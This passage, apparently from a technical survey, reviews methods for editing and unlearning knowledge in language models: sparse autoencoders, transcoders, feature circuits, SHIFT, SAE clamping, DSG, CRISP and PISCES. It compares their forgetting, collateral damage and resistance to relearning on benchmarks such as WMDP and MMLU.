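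Ronchetti proposes a projection similar to AlphaEdit's, but it protects the directions used by harmless questions from the same field as the hazardous ones, rather than those used by general text. The method changes only the attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers. On average, just 8% of the dimensions there covered 95% of the activity on harmless questions.

The table shows results before and after unlearning for three models with three to four billion parameters. The first column gives the share of hazardous requests in ConceptGuard that each model answered.

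| Model | Hazardous requests answered | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Qwen refused many more hazardous requests but kept nearly all of its multiple-choice knowledge about cyberattacks. Granite lost much of that knowledge, and its general ability fell by 20 points. In every setting that Ronchetti tried, MMLU scores fell whenever knowledge of cyberattacks fell substantially. The method had hardly any effect on refusals in a fourth model, which almost never refused requests before the method was applied.

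All the models still answered at least 99.6% of the matched harmless questions, but this figure includes wrong answers. Granite's rate stayed at almost 100% while its MMLU score collapsed, so the measure can miss severe damage to the expertise the method should protect.

Ronchetti also reports that Qwen did not regain its hazardous knowledge during 100 steps of further training. But there was little to regain, because unlearning had lowered its score by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance on a test of 1,987 questions.

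### Erased knowledge after later edits

When engineers edit a model repeatedly to meet new deletion requests, each edit may also undo an earlier removal by altering shared weights that helped to suppress the earlier fact. Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, tested this by removing facts about the Eiffel Tower, the Colosseum and insulin, in that order, from three models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion parameters.

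In Qwen2-0.5B, the loss on the correct answer about the Eiffel Tower rose from 0.05 to 8.91 when Schessl removed the fact. It then fell to 5.21 after the Colosseum edit and to 4.85 after the insulin edit. In Qwen3-0.6B, the loss rose from 13.20 before falling to 9.88 by the end of the sequence. The third model had hardly learned the fact to start with, and showed only a weak effect.

These large falls in loss mean the suppressed answer became more likely, but the model was still very unlikely to give it. A loss of 4.85 corresponds to a probability of about 0.8% for each token of the answer, compared with about 95% before any editing.

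The order of edits also mattered, especially for related facts. Removing the Eiffel Tower fact and then the Louvre fact gave a very different model from removing them in reverse order. In Qwen3-0.6B, the loss on the Colosseum fact, which neither edit targeted, was 0.85 after one order and 6.50 after the other. With every edit, the activations for facts that Schessl had not yet removed moved further from their original pattern.

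Schessl tested only six facts, one removal method and one edit strength, and did not repeat the experiment with other randomly chosen facts or prompts. Very small models may also have less capacity to store facts separately, so the effect could be weaker in larger ones. Still, retesting earlier removals after each new edit would take little work compared with the editing itself.

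## Features as targets for editing

Edits to components and weight matrices often cause collateral damage because the same units contribute to many tasks. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) proposes editing features instead. If an MLP block's output is a sum of many features, an engineer could remove one feature and leave the rest of the output intact.

### The argument and its assumptions

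Marks and colleagues argue that attention heads and MLP blocks usually have several unrelated roles, so knowing that a particular head or block matters for a task is hard to put to practical use. Neurons are much smaller but rarely have a clear meaning either. Researchers can train a classifier to find the direction for a chosen property, such as gender, but they must already suspect that the property matters. A method that learns features without labels could also find ones that nobody expected.

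Results for circuits of components and neurons give another reason to try features. Li and Subramani conclude that components are too coarse to isolate what is specific to a task, and that MLP neurons are too fine to describe the task in general because few of them recur across prompts. A feature active on most prompts of one task and few prompts of other tasks could avoid both problems, but Li and Subramani's preliminary tests suggest that feature circuits do not achieve this.

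One of the proposal's three assumptions is that features are separable, meaning that each has its own direction and an engineer can change the strength of one without changing the others. This may not hold for some concepts. Shi and colleagues describe language models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A circle takes two dimensions, so removing a single direction would distort it without removing the concept.

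Another assumption is that the learned dictionary contains the model's own features. Training produces a dictionary even if the model does not represent information as a sparse sum of directions. Researchers therefore call the dictionary's units latents and treat the claim that a latent matches a feature as a hypothesis.

For an edit to work, the model also has to use the feature. Activations contain a lot of information that later layers may not use, and Shi and colleagues note that classifiers can read many properties even from networks with random weights. Only an intervention can show that changing a latent changes the model's behaviour.

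### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. The encoder converts an activation x into a long list of latent strengths, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. In the version that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a six-layer open model, the equations are

encoding: f(x) = ReLU(W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)

decoding: x̂ = W_D f(x) + b_D.

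ReLU replaces negative values with zero. W_E and W_D are learned matrices, and b_E and b_D are learned constants. Column i of W_D is the direction vᵢ that latent i writes to, and fᵢ(x) is that latent's strength. The dictionary has 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions.

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few latents and keeping their strengths small. The directions must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Marks and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and trained on about two billion tokens. In the SAEs for the residual stream, an average of 54 to 108 latents are active per token, depending on the layer.

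The reconstruction is never exact, so the full decomposition includes an error term ε:

x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b_D + ε(x).

In the earlier version of the paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) put the reconstruction error at 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Errors of this size are enough to affect the model, since replacing the residual stream at one layer of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.24 to 0.58. An editor that aims to change one feature should therefore keep the error term and add it back.

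The sparsity penalty makes latents activate too weakly. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and a single latent has exactly the right direction. Training then minimises (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the latent's activation, which gives f = 1 − λ/2, or 0.95 when λ is 0.1. The missing 0.05 goes into the error term, so setting the latent to zero leaves 5% of the feature behind.

Later designs reduce this problem. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which Marks and colleagues used for Gemma-2-2B, have 16,384 latents each, and every latent has its own learned threshold. A latent's strength is set to zero below its threshold and left unchanged above it. The penalty depends on how many latents are active, so shrinking the active ones does not lower it. Shi and colleagues also describe TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input and set the others to zero.

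### Removing one latent or the whole component

To ablate latent i, the editor subtracts its contribution from the activation:

x′ = x − fᵢ(x)vᵢ.

In an invented example, an MLP block has a three-dimensional output. When the input is a female nurse's biography, a latent for female-related words has strength 2 and direction (1, 0, 0), and a latent for nursing has strength 3 and direction (0, 1, 0). The error term is (0, 0, 0.5).

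| Edit | Block's output | Female-related words | Nursing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 3, 0.5) | 2 | 3 |
| Subtract the latent for female-related words | (0, 3, 0.5) | 0 | 3 |
| Ablate the block | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the latent moves the output by a distance of 2, while ablating the block moves it by about 3.6 and also removes the information about nursing. On a male nurse's biography with no female-related words, the latent has strength 0, so subtracting it changes nothing, but ablating the block still removes the information about nursing.

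If a latent's direction overlaps with another feature's direction, as can happen in superposition, subtracting the latent also affects that feature. Subtracting fᵢ(x)vᵢ changes the output's dot product with any direction w by −fᵢ(x)(vᵢ · w).

Subtracting a latent can even change the output more than ablating the block does. Suppose two latents each have strength 2 and their directions have a dot product of −0.9. They mostly cancel, leaving an output of length about 0.9. Ablating the block therefore changes the output by about 0.9, while removing one latent changes it by 2. A feature edit is smaller than ablating the block only if the latent accounts for a limited part of the output and doesn't cancel against others.

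### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the model, but not how an MLP block computed it. A transcoder learns to predict the block's output from its input, again through a sparse set of latents. Each latent has one direction in the input space, which determines when it is active, and another in the output space, which determines what it adds to the prediction.

This makes it easier to trace connections between latents in different layers. According to Shi and colleagues, the direct contribution of latent i to the input of a later latent j is

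zᵢ · (Dᵢ · uⱼ),

where zᵢ is the strength of latent i, Dᵢ is the direction it writes to and uⱼ is the direction that latent j reads. Only zᵢ depends on the prompt. With SAEs, a connection that passes through an MLP block also passes through the block's non-linear function, so the whole connection depends on the prompt.

An engineer could edit a model by subtracting a transcoder latent's contribution, zᵢDᵢ, from the real block's output. But the transcoder only approximates the block and might produce a similar output by different steps. Its connections also leave out how the model decides where to attend. Shi and colleagues report that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on accuracy in GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, but did worse in six layers of Gemma-2-2B. Differences in training might explain these conflicting results.

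In a cross-layer transcoder, one latent can write to the outputs of several MLP blocks. This avoids learning the same feature again at each layer, but ablating the latent would require a change at every layer it writes to.

### Building a circuit from features

To find which latents to edit, Marks and colleagues build circuits in which the nodes are latents and error terms. They have SAEs for the outputs of whole attention layers, the outputs of MLP blocks and the residual stream. A latent may therefore combine contributions from several heads or, in the residual stream, from many earlier components. Their method works as follows:

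1. Replace each activation x with Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b_D + ε(x). The two are numerically equal, so the model's output stays the same, but the latents and errors become separate variables in the computation.
2. Estimate how much each latent and each error term affects a chosen measure of behaviour, m.
3. Average these scores over the examples and keep the nodes whose absolute score exceeds a threshold.
4. Score the connections between the remaining nodes in a similar way, and keep those above a second threshold.

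When the SAEs are spliced in, the error is calculated as x minus the reconstruction, so any change to a latent would produce an opposite change in the error, and the two would cancel. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the error as a constant when they calculate the gradients for the latents.

For a clean prompt x and a corrupted prompt x′, the score of latent i is

(fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)) · average of ∂m/∂fᵢ.

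Marks and colleagues average over ten blends of the latent's clean and corrupted values, using zero as the corrupted value when there is no corrupted prompt. EAP-IG uses the same idea but blends the token embeddings. To score a connection from u to a later node d, Marks and colleagues estimate the effect of changing u while holding all the nodes in between at their clean values, so that the change can reach d only directly.

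They tested the method on sentences where the verb has to agree with the subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". About 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2-2B accounted for most of each model's performance. When they used single coordinates of the activations instead of latents, they needed about 1,500 and 50,000 to account for half. (They call these coordinates "neurons", but they are not only MLP neurons.)

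This comparison favors the feature circuits, because an error term is a whole vector and can carry much more information than one coordinate. Removing the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted by hand were also smaller, with 86 and 223 nodes, and recovered only 21% of performance.

A test closer to editing is to ablate the circuit and keep everything else. Ablating only a few nodes eliminated performance on the task, even with all the error terms left in place. Achieving the same effect with single coordinates required ablating hundreds in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B. A few latents can therefore be effective targets for editing, although this test does not measure damage to other tasks.

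Different tasks can share features too. The circuits for subject-verb agreement across a prepositional phrase ("near the cars") and across a relative clause ("that the managers like") share more than 85% of their features. Many of the features that detect singular or plural nouns also appear in the circuits for simple sentences. In a separate search for behaviours in ordinary text, Marks and colleagues found succession features in Pythia-70M that increment many different numbers and letters. Editing a feature can leave a component's unrelated functions intact, but it also affects any other task that needs that feature.

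### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used feature circuits to edit a classifier that relied on the wrong information. In their technique, Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), a person inspects the latents in the classifier's circuit and removes those irrelevant to the task.

The classifier has to decide whether a short biography describes a professor or a nurse. All the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women, so it can get every training example right by predicting gender. The test data contain equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses, so a classifier that used only gender would be right half the time.

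The classifier is a simple linear one. It takes the average of a language model's residual stream over all the tokens in a biography, at layer 4 of Pythia-70M or layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B. SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Find the circuit of latents that affects the classifier's predictions on the training data. It had 67 latents in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma-2-2B.
2. For each latent, read the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely, then judge whether it is relevant to profession.
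3. Ablate the irrelevant latents. These were 55 of the 67 and 43 of the 46.
4. Optionally, train the linear classifier again on the same biased data, with the latents still ablated.

The latents that Marks and colleagues removed include one that responds to female-related words in women's biographies and promotes words such as "husband" and "née". They kept one that responds to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). No step of their method uses examples that break the correlation between gender and profession.

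They compared SHIFT with five alternatives. One ablates as many latents as SHIFT does, but picks them at random. Concept bottleneck probing trains a new classifier whose only inputs are a biography's similarity to each of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". Two other methods use the balanced test data to choose the latents or coordinates that contribute most to predicting gender. The last trains a classifier directly on balanced data.

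The table shows accuracy on balanced data. Gender accuracy should be close to 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
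| Random latents ablated | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 90.2% | 60.1% | 50.1% | 67.7% | 86.7% |
| Latents chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 80.8% | 54.3% | 53.7% | 62.9% | 56.7% |
| Coordinates chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 65.1% | 73.2% | 84.3% | 41.5% | 5.6% |
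| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

SHIFT removed almost all the classifier's dependence on gender in both models. In Gemma-2-2B, profession accuracy was still well below that of a classifier trained on balanced data, but retraining the classifier closed the gap. The ablated model must therefore have kept the information about profession. The original classifier was probably less accurate because the ablations had shifted the activations.

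Choosing latents by hand worked about as well as choosing them with the balanced data. The latents were also easier to interpret than single coordinates. Raters recruited from a group of machine learning researchers gave the latents most important to the Pythia classifier an interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the most important coordinates. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used coordinates because they could not tell which ones were irrelevant.

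### How far the SHIFT results go

Shi and colleagues see the random ablations as evidence that SHIFT's effect depends on which latents are removed. But this control is weak if the random latents came from the whole dictionary. Only about 100 of the 16,384 latents in each Gemma SAE are active on a typical token, so most of the 43 random latents would have been inactive, and ablating them would have changed nothing. A stronger control would ablate random latents that are as active as the chosen ones.

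The comparison with coordinates has a similar weakness. Marks and colleagues suggest that ablating coordinates failed because the ones that matter most for gender also help to predict profession. That is plausible, but they ablated only 55 or 43 coordinates, and in the agreement experiments ablation had a large effect only with hundreds or thousands. Shi and colleagues add that the two methods used different ablations, setting latents to zero but coordinates to their averages, and that there may be better ways to select neurons.

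Without retraining, SHIFT did worse than concept bottleneck probing in Gemma-2-2B but better in Pythia-70M. With retraining, SHIFT did better in both models. The retrained version is arguably the fairer comparison, because concept bottleneck probing also trains its classifier on the biased data.

Shi and colleagues point out that nobody compared SHIFT with removing a gender direction found by supervised training. Training on the biased biographies could not isolate such a direction, because gender and profession always coincide in them. But an engineer who already suspected that gender was the problem could find a gender direction using other text, and removing it might work as well as removing the 55 latents.

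SHIFT removes the need for labelled examples that separate gender from profession, but the person inspecting the latents still has to know the task and recognise that gender is irrelevant to it. This could be harder if the unwanted cue were unfamiliar or if a latent responded to both relevant and irrelevant words. The experiment covers only one pair of professions and one unwanted cue, which predicts the label perfectly.

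Two choices in the Gemma experiment may also have affected the result. Marks and colleagues chose the layer where the original classifier generalised worst, which left the most room for improvement, and they needed the balanced data to identify it. They also left in place the latents that respond mainly to the beginning-of-text token because these are hard to interpret, even though they can strongly affect the output.

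Later work automated the selection of latents to compare different SAEs. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), a language model takes over the human's role and filters out latents that don't seem related to the unwanted cue. Scores with and without this filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the filter did not greatly change which SAEs scored well. *SAEBench* (2025) extends the test to other pairs of professions and to Amazon reviews. Its score is the improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement:

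(accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before).

For profession accuracy in the SHIFT experiment, this score is 0.86 for Pythia-70M and 0.30 for Gemma-2-2B before retraining, if the classifier trained on balanced data is treated as the best possible. But the score measures only success on the intended task, and Marks and colleagues tested the edited models only as classifiers. Removing latents for female names and pronouns could easily harm a language model's ability to write about women, and their experiment would not detect it.

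### Run-time edits and permanent edits

SHIFT ablates the chosen latents while the model runs, computing them and removing their contributions each time the model processes a biography. Retraining changes only the small linear classifier, so the language model's weights stay the same.

An editor can also clamp a latent to a chosen value c:

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x))vᵢ.

Ablation sets c to zero, which changes the activation only where the latent is active. Clamping to a positive value changes the activation at every token where it is applied, including tokens where the feature would normally be absent. A related method, steering, adds a fixed multiple of vᵢ to the activation.

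Shi and colleagues describe a steering experiment with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions, all of which the model normally answered correctly. When the prompts also expressed a harmful intention, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Steering against a single refusal latent raised it to 93%. The experiment shows that one latent can have a large effect, but it did not broadly test other behaviour.

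Run-time edits are easy to adjust or switch off. Editing one latent in an ordinary SAE takes little compute, because it uses only that latent's encoder row and decoder column. Editing one in a TopK SAE takes more compute, because whether a latent is active depends on how strong the others are.

But Shi and colleagues note that run-time edits leave the trained weights intact, which limits any claim that the model has unlearned something. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edit, so the edit protects the model only while the developer controls how it runs.

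To make the change permanent, an engineer has to build it into the weights, and this can lose some of the precision. Suppose that an SAE reads the output x = Wa of an MLP block, where a contains the block's neuron activations. The simplest permanent edit replaces W with

W′ = W − veᵀW,

where v is the direction the latent writes to and e is the direction its encoder reads. This subtracts (e · x)v from the output. It has no threshold, so it also changes the output on inputs where the latent is inactive.

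For example, suppose that a latent's strength is ReLU(e · x − 1).

| Value of e · x | Run-time ablation subtracts | Weight edit subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2v | 3v |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8v |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.5v |

The weight edit is a rank-one change, like a ROME edit. Projections like those in AlphaEdit could protect some inputs, but the edit would still lack the latent's threshold.

Transcoders offer a more exact solution in principle. Because a transcoder latent reads the block's input, an engineer could add one hidden unit to the block to compute the same strength zᵢ and write −zᵢDᵢ. This reproduces the run-time ablation exactly if the new unit can use the same non-linear function as the latent. However, someone with access to the weights could find the added unit and delete it.

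The engineer could instead train the existing weights to imitate the model with the run-time edit. The result would have no separate unit to delete, but training would again change weights that other tasks use. The engineer would therefore have to test the retrained model for collateral damage, even if the run-time edit had caused none.

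## Whether feature edits do less damage

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on a profession classifier, so their results don't show what else the language model lost when they removed its gender latents. Li and Subramani measured damage across tasks, comparing feature circuits built from SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B with component and neuron circuits for the same six tasks. Editing feature circuits damaged other tasks much less than editing component circuits did, but no less than editing neuron circuits. Unlearning researchers choose latents more selectively, and some report less collateral damage than fine-tuning causes.

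### Circuits made of features

Li and Subramani used a separate Gemma Scope SAE for the residual stream after each of the model's 26 layers, for a total of 425,984 latents. EAP-IG gives a latent a score of zero unless its activation differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, so only 10,700 to 31,100 latents per prompt had nonzero scores. Li and Subramani put the top 10% of these in the prompt's circuit, then kept the latents that appeared in the circuits of at least half of a task's prompts.

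The table gives averages over the six tasks. The last column is the specificity gap as a percentage of the model's intact accuracy.

| Circuit | Units in task circuit | Reuse across prompts | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | about 23 | at least 91% | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 2,242 | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 226 | 17.3% | 28.3% |

The gaps for neurons and latents are within eight points of each other on every task. Ablating another task's feature circuit removed 26% to 31% of the model's accuracy on addition, colours and the two sets of science questions, as with neurons.

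Feature circuits have about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits, largely because of the selection rule. The top 10% of the model's neurons is about 24,000 per prompt, while the top 10% of the scored latents is only 1,070 to 3,110, so feature circuits start out 8 to 22 times smaller. Ablating a task's feature circuit still damages the task about as much as ablating its neuron circuit. However, the number of units does not measure the size of an edit, because one residual-stream latent can combine the outputs of many components.

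The higher reuse of latents comes mostly from addition, where reuse is 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. Without addition, the averages are about 12.6% for latents and 10.5% for neurons. If a latent has to recur in 75% of prompts instead of half to count as reused, reuse is at most 8.4% on any task.

An engineer could make better lists of features than these circuits. Attribution selects latents that matter for one task, whether or not they matter for others. SHIFT has a person remove latents from the list, and most unlearning methods select latents that are active on the forget set but rarely on other text.

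### When a fixed list of features fails

Editing a fixed list of features can leave performance on a task unchanged. In the indirect-object task, 256 latents recur in at least half of the prompts, but ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. When Li and Subramani instead ablated each prompt's own circuit, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

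A prompt's own circuit is also more than four times as large as the shared set, at roughly 1,100 latents, so part of the larger effect of ablating it may come from removing more of the model.

Li and Subramani's conclusion is plausible if many of the latents stand for particular names. A mover head copies whichever name it attends to, so the same head can appear in the circuit for every prompt. The copied name might activate one latent for "Matthew" and a different one for "Robert", and neither would recur in half of the prompts. A list of common latents would then miss the ones that matter for the task. Adding all the latents for individual names would make the list more complete, but ablating them could harm the model's performance on any text that mentions those names.

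An engineer could avoid a fixed list by choosing latents separately for each prompt. But EAP-IG needs the correct answer and a corrupted version of the prompt, which usually aren't available when people use a model.

A fixed list of latents can work for other tasks. Ablating the shared latents for addition removed all of the model's accuracy on addition. For science questions, only 2% to 5% of a prompt's circuit belongs to the shared set, but ablating that set still removed more than half of the model's accuracy, so reuse alone does not predict whether a fixed list will work. A fixed list may work well for unlearning a subject, because texts on the same subject, such as viruses, probably activate many of the same latents.

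### Clamping features while the model runs

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. They tested each model only on the WMDP questions it had answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options. They compared their edits with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text while preserving them on ordinary text.

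Farrell and colleagues tested a latent in Gemma-2B that responds to text about evolution and natural selection. Its maximum activation on hazardous biology texts was 10.88. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect on how the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The model switched to a wrong answer only when they clamped the latent to between −18 and −20.

At a token where the latent is at its maximum, clamping it to −20 moves the activation by 30.88, nearly three times as far as ablation does. It also affects any other feature with an overlapping direction nearly three times as much. In this case, however, accuracy on unrelated questions did not fall even at −30.

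Farrell and colleagues then clamped 10 to 50 latents at once in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. At similar levels of forgetting, clamping hurt performance on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but it raised prediction loss on ordinary web text less. They judged that SAE-based unlearning was not yet competitive with fine-tuning.

Comparing methods at similar levels of forgetting matters because a weaker edit usually does less damage. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) did not hold forgetting equal in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, which tested two ways of making clamping more selective in Gemma-2-2B. One clamps a hazard-related latent only when its strength exceeds a small threshold. The other clamps a single latent, whose automatic label associates it with refusal, when any of the selected latents exceeds a threshold.

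| Method | Hazardous biology | MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamping selected latents | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Clamping the refusal latent | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Both kinds of clamping made the model forget more than RMU did, but they also did more damage. Khoriaty and colleagues score each method by multiplying the share of above-chance accuracy the model keeps on MMLU by the share it loses on hazardous questions. The best clamping method scores 0.82 and RMU scores 0.81. These scores don't show which method would do less damage if both made the model forget the same amount.

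In Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, the decision to intervene depends on the whole prompt. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), chooses latents that are much more active on the forget set than on the retain set. For a new prompt x, it calculates

ρ(x) = tokens with at least one chosen latent active / all tokens in x.

If ρ(x) is above a threshold, DSG clamps all the chosen latents to a large negative value at every token. Otherwise it doesn't intervene. For hazardous biology, Muhamed and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of ρ on Wikipedia text, so DSG would intervene on about 5% of that text.

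Each method's settings were tuned for the strongest forgetting that kept at least 99% of the original performance on unrelated questions. The table includes only questions that the original instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B answered correctly in every ordering of the answer choices.

| Method | Hazardous biology | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Farrell and colleagues' clamping | 59.2% | 99.0% |
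| DSG | 29.6% | 99.3% |

This comparison holds retained ability, rather than forgetting, roughly equal, which also prevents a weak edit from looking good. Guessing would score 25%, so DSG removed most of the measured knowledge. But the unrelated questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so a method could pass this test and still intervene on many harmless biology questions.

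Much of the improvement seems to come from deciding when to intervene. When Muhamed and colleagues removed the prompt classifier and used strong clamps on every prompt, hazardous knowledge still fell, but so did MMLU accuracy. The latents alone were not precise enough to leave other behaviour intact. Refusing every prompt the classifier detects would be a useful baseline for testing whether the feature edit adds anything.

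Muhamed and colleagues also tested forget and retain sets that were more closely related. They fine-tuned the model on BBC news articles and drew both sets from those articles. One baseline, GradDiff, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. GradDiff lowered the score for knowledge of the forget set from 29.5 to 0.7, and DSG lowered it to 0.4. The score on the retain set fell from 26.8 to 7.8 with GradDiff and to 25.7 with DSG.

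This is close to a comparison at equal forgetting, and it strongly favours DSG. However, GradDiff caused more forgetting by one measure. It reduced the score for reproducing the articles word for word from 21.2 to 2.8, while DSG reduced it to 11.8.

### Building feature edits into the weights

Because run-time clamps protect only a model that its developer controls, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, fine-tune the model to suppress the features itself. The method works as follows:

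1. Choose latents that are active on many more tokens in the hazardous texts than in harmless texts from the same field. Keep those whose total activation is also much higher on the hazardous texts.
2. Add small trainable matrices to the model's weights, as in MCircKE.
3. Train these matrices to reduce the chosen latents' strengths on hazardous texts. Further loss terms keep activations close to the original on harmless texts and on a small set of fluent sentences about the field.

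Once training ends, the model no longer needs the SAE. The chosen latents determine what the training suppresses, but nothing confines the weight change to their directions, so protecting other behaviour depends on the loss on harmless texts.

The table shows the biology results. ELM is another fine-tuning method, which trains the model to treat a hazardous topic as it would a harmless alternative. "Ordinary biology" means high-school and college biology questions, which are a stricter test than history or geography questions.

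| Model | Method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Before unlearning | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% |
| | ELM | 27.8% | 40.5% | 35.8% |
| | RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| | CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before unlearning | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% |
| | ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% |
| | RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% |
| | CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% |

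In Llama, CRISP caused more forgetting than the other methods and did less damage, so unequal forgetting can't explain its advantage. In Gemma, it caused slightly less forgetting than RMU and ELM. Ashuach and colleagues also compared the methods at matched levels of forgetting. They tried 200 settings for each method and plotted the highest accuracy on ordinary biology at each level of accuracy on hazardous biology. CRISP did better in both models.

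The advantage did not extend to cybersecurity. When compared at equal levels of forgetting, all three methods gave similar results in Llama, and CRISP and RMU were about equal in Gemma. One reason may be that the models knew less about cyberattacks to begin with. Gemma scored only 33.9% on the hazardous questions before unlearning, not far above guessing, so this test can't show much difference between the methods.

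*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) introduces PISCES, a method that edits weights more directly. It removes a concept, such as Harry Potter, from the vectors through which MLP neurons write to the residual stream. An MLP block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, so an SAE trained on the block's outputs can also break down the individual vectors into features.

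PISCES first finds latents that mainly raise or lower the logits of words related to the concept, and a person checks the list. It then selects the neuron vectors that contain a lot of any of these latents. Let mᵢ be the amount of a concept latent in vector vᵢ, m̂ the largest amount in any vector, and w the latent's direction. PISCES changes mᵢ to −μm̂, where μ sets the strength of the edit. Leaving aside reconstruction error, the new vector is

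v̄ᵢ = vᵢ − (mᵢ + μm̂)w.

On any input, the block's output changes by

−Σ aᵢ(mᵢ + μm̂)w, summed over the edited neurons.

The edit therefore affects every input that activates these neurons, including those unrelated to the concept. As with a ROME edit, the change may do little harm where later components don't use the added direction.

The table shows results for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, as percentages of the original model's performance. The first column is accuracy on open questions about the erased concept.

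| Method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1% | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5% | 40.1% | 57.0% |
| ELM | 15.0% | 53.9% | 89.3% |
| RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 92.3% |
| PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 97.2% |

PISCES did much less damage to similar subjects than ELM, and the two methods erased almost the same amount, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not set out to match forgetting here. RMU erased less than PISCES and still did more damage to general knowledge. It also scored lower on similar subjects, though the uncertainty ranges for the two methods overlap. MEMIT and AlphaEdit may have done poorly because they edit facts one at a time, while a concept involves many facts.

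A later comparison, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), found that feature edits had no consistent advantage in forgetting. It applied PISCES, CRISP and RMU to eight concepts, including baseball, gambling and uranium, after tuning each method on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on open questions about the erased concepts was as follows:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 8.2% | 4.8% |
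| PISCES | 6.5% | 5.3% |
| CRISP | 2.5% | 5.5% |

All three methods worked well on these concepts, and RMU erased slightly more of the target knowledge than either feature method in Llama. The case for PISCES and CRISP therefore depends on whether they do less damage or make the erased knowledge harder to restore.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well their PISCES edits survive retraining that could restore the erased knowledge. In Gemma, retraining brought accuracy on the erased concepts back to 79.4% of its original level after erasure with RMU and to 85.4% after erasure with ELM. They report that, across their experiments, PISCES was 28% to 38% more robust to relearning than existing methods.

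Resistance to relearning can also be a side effect of damage. After MEMIT, relearning brought accuracy back to only 52.1%, but MEMIT had already removed almost half of the model's general knowledge, and a model with that much damage may learn poorly in general. PISCES left nearly all of the model's general knowledge intact, so damage is a less likely explanation for its result.

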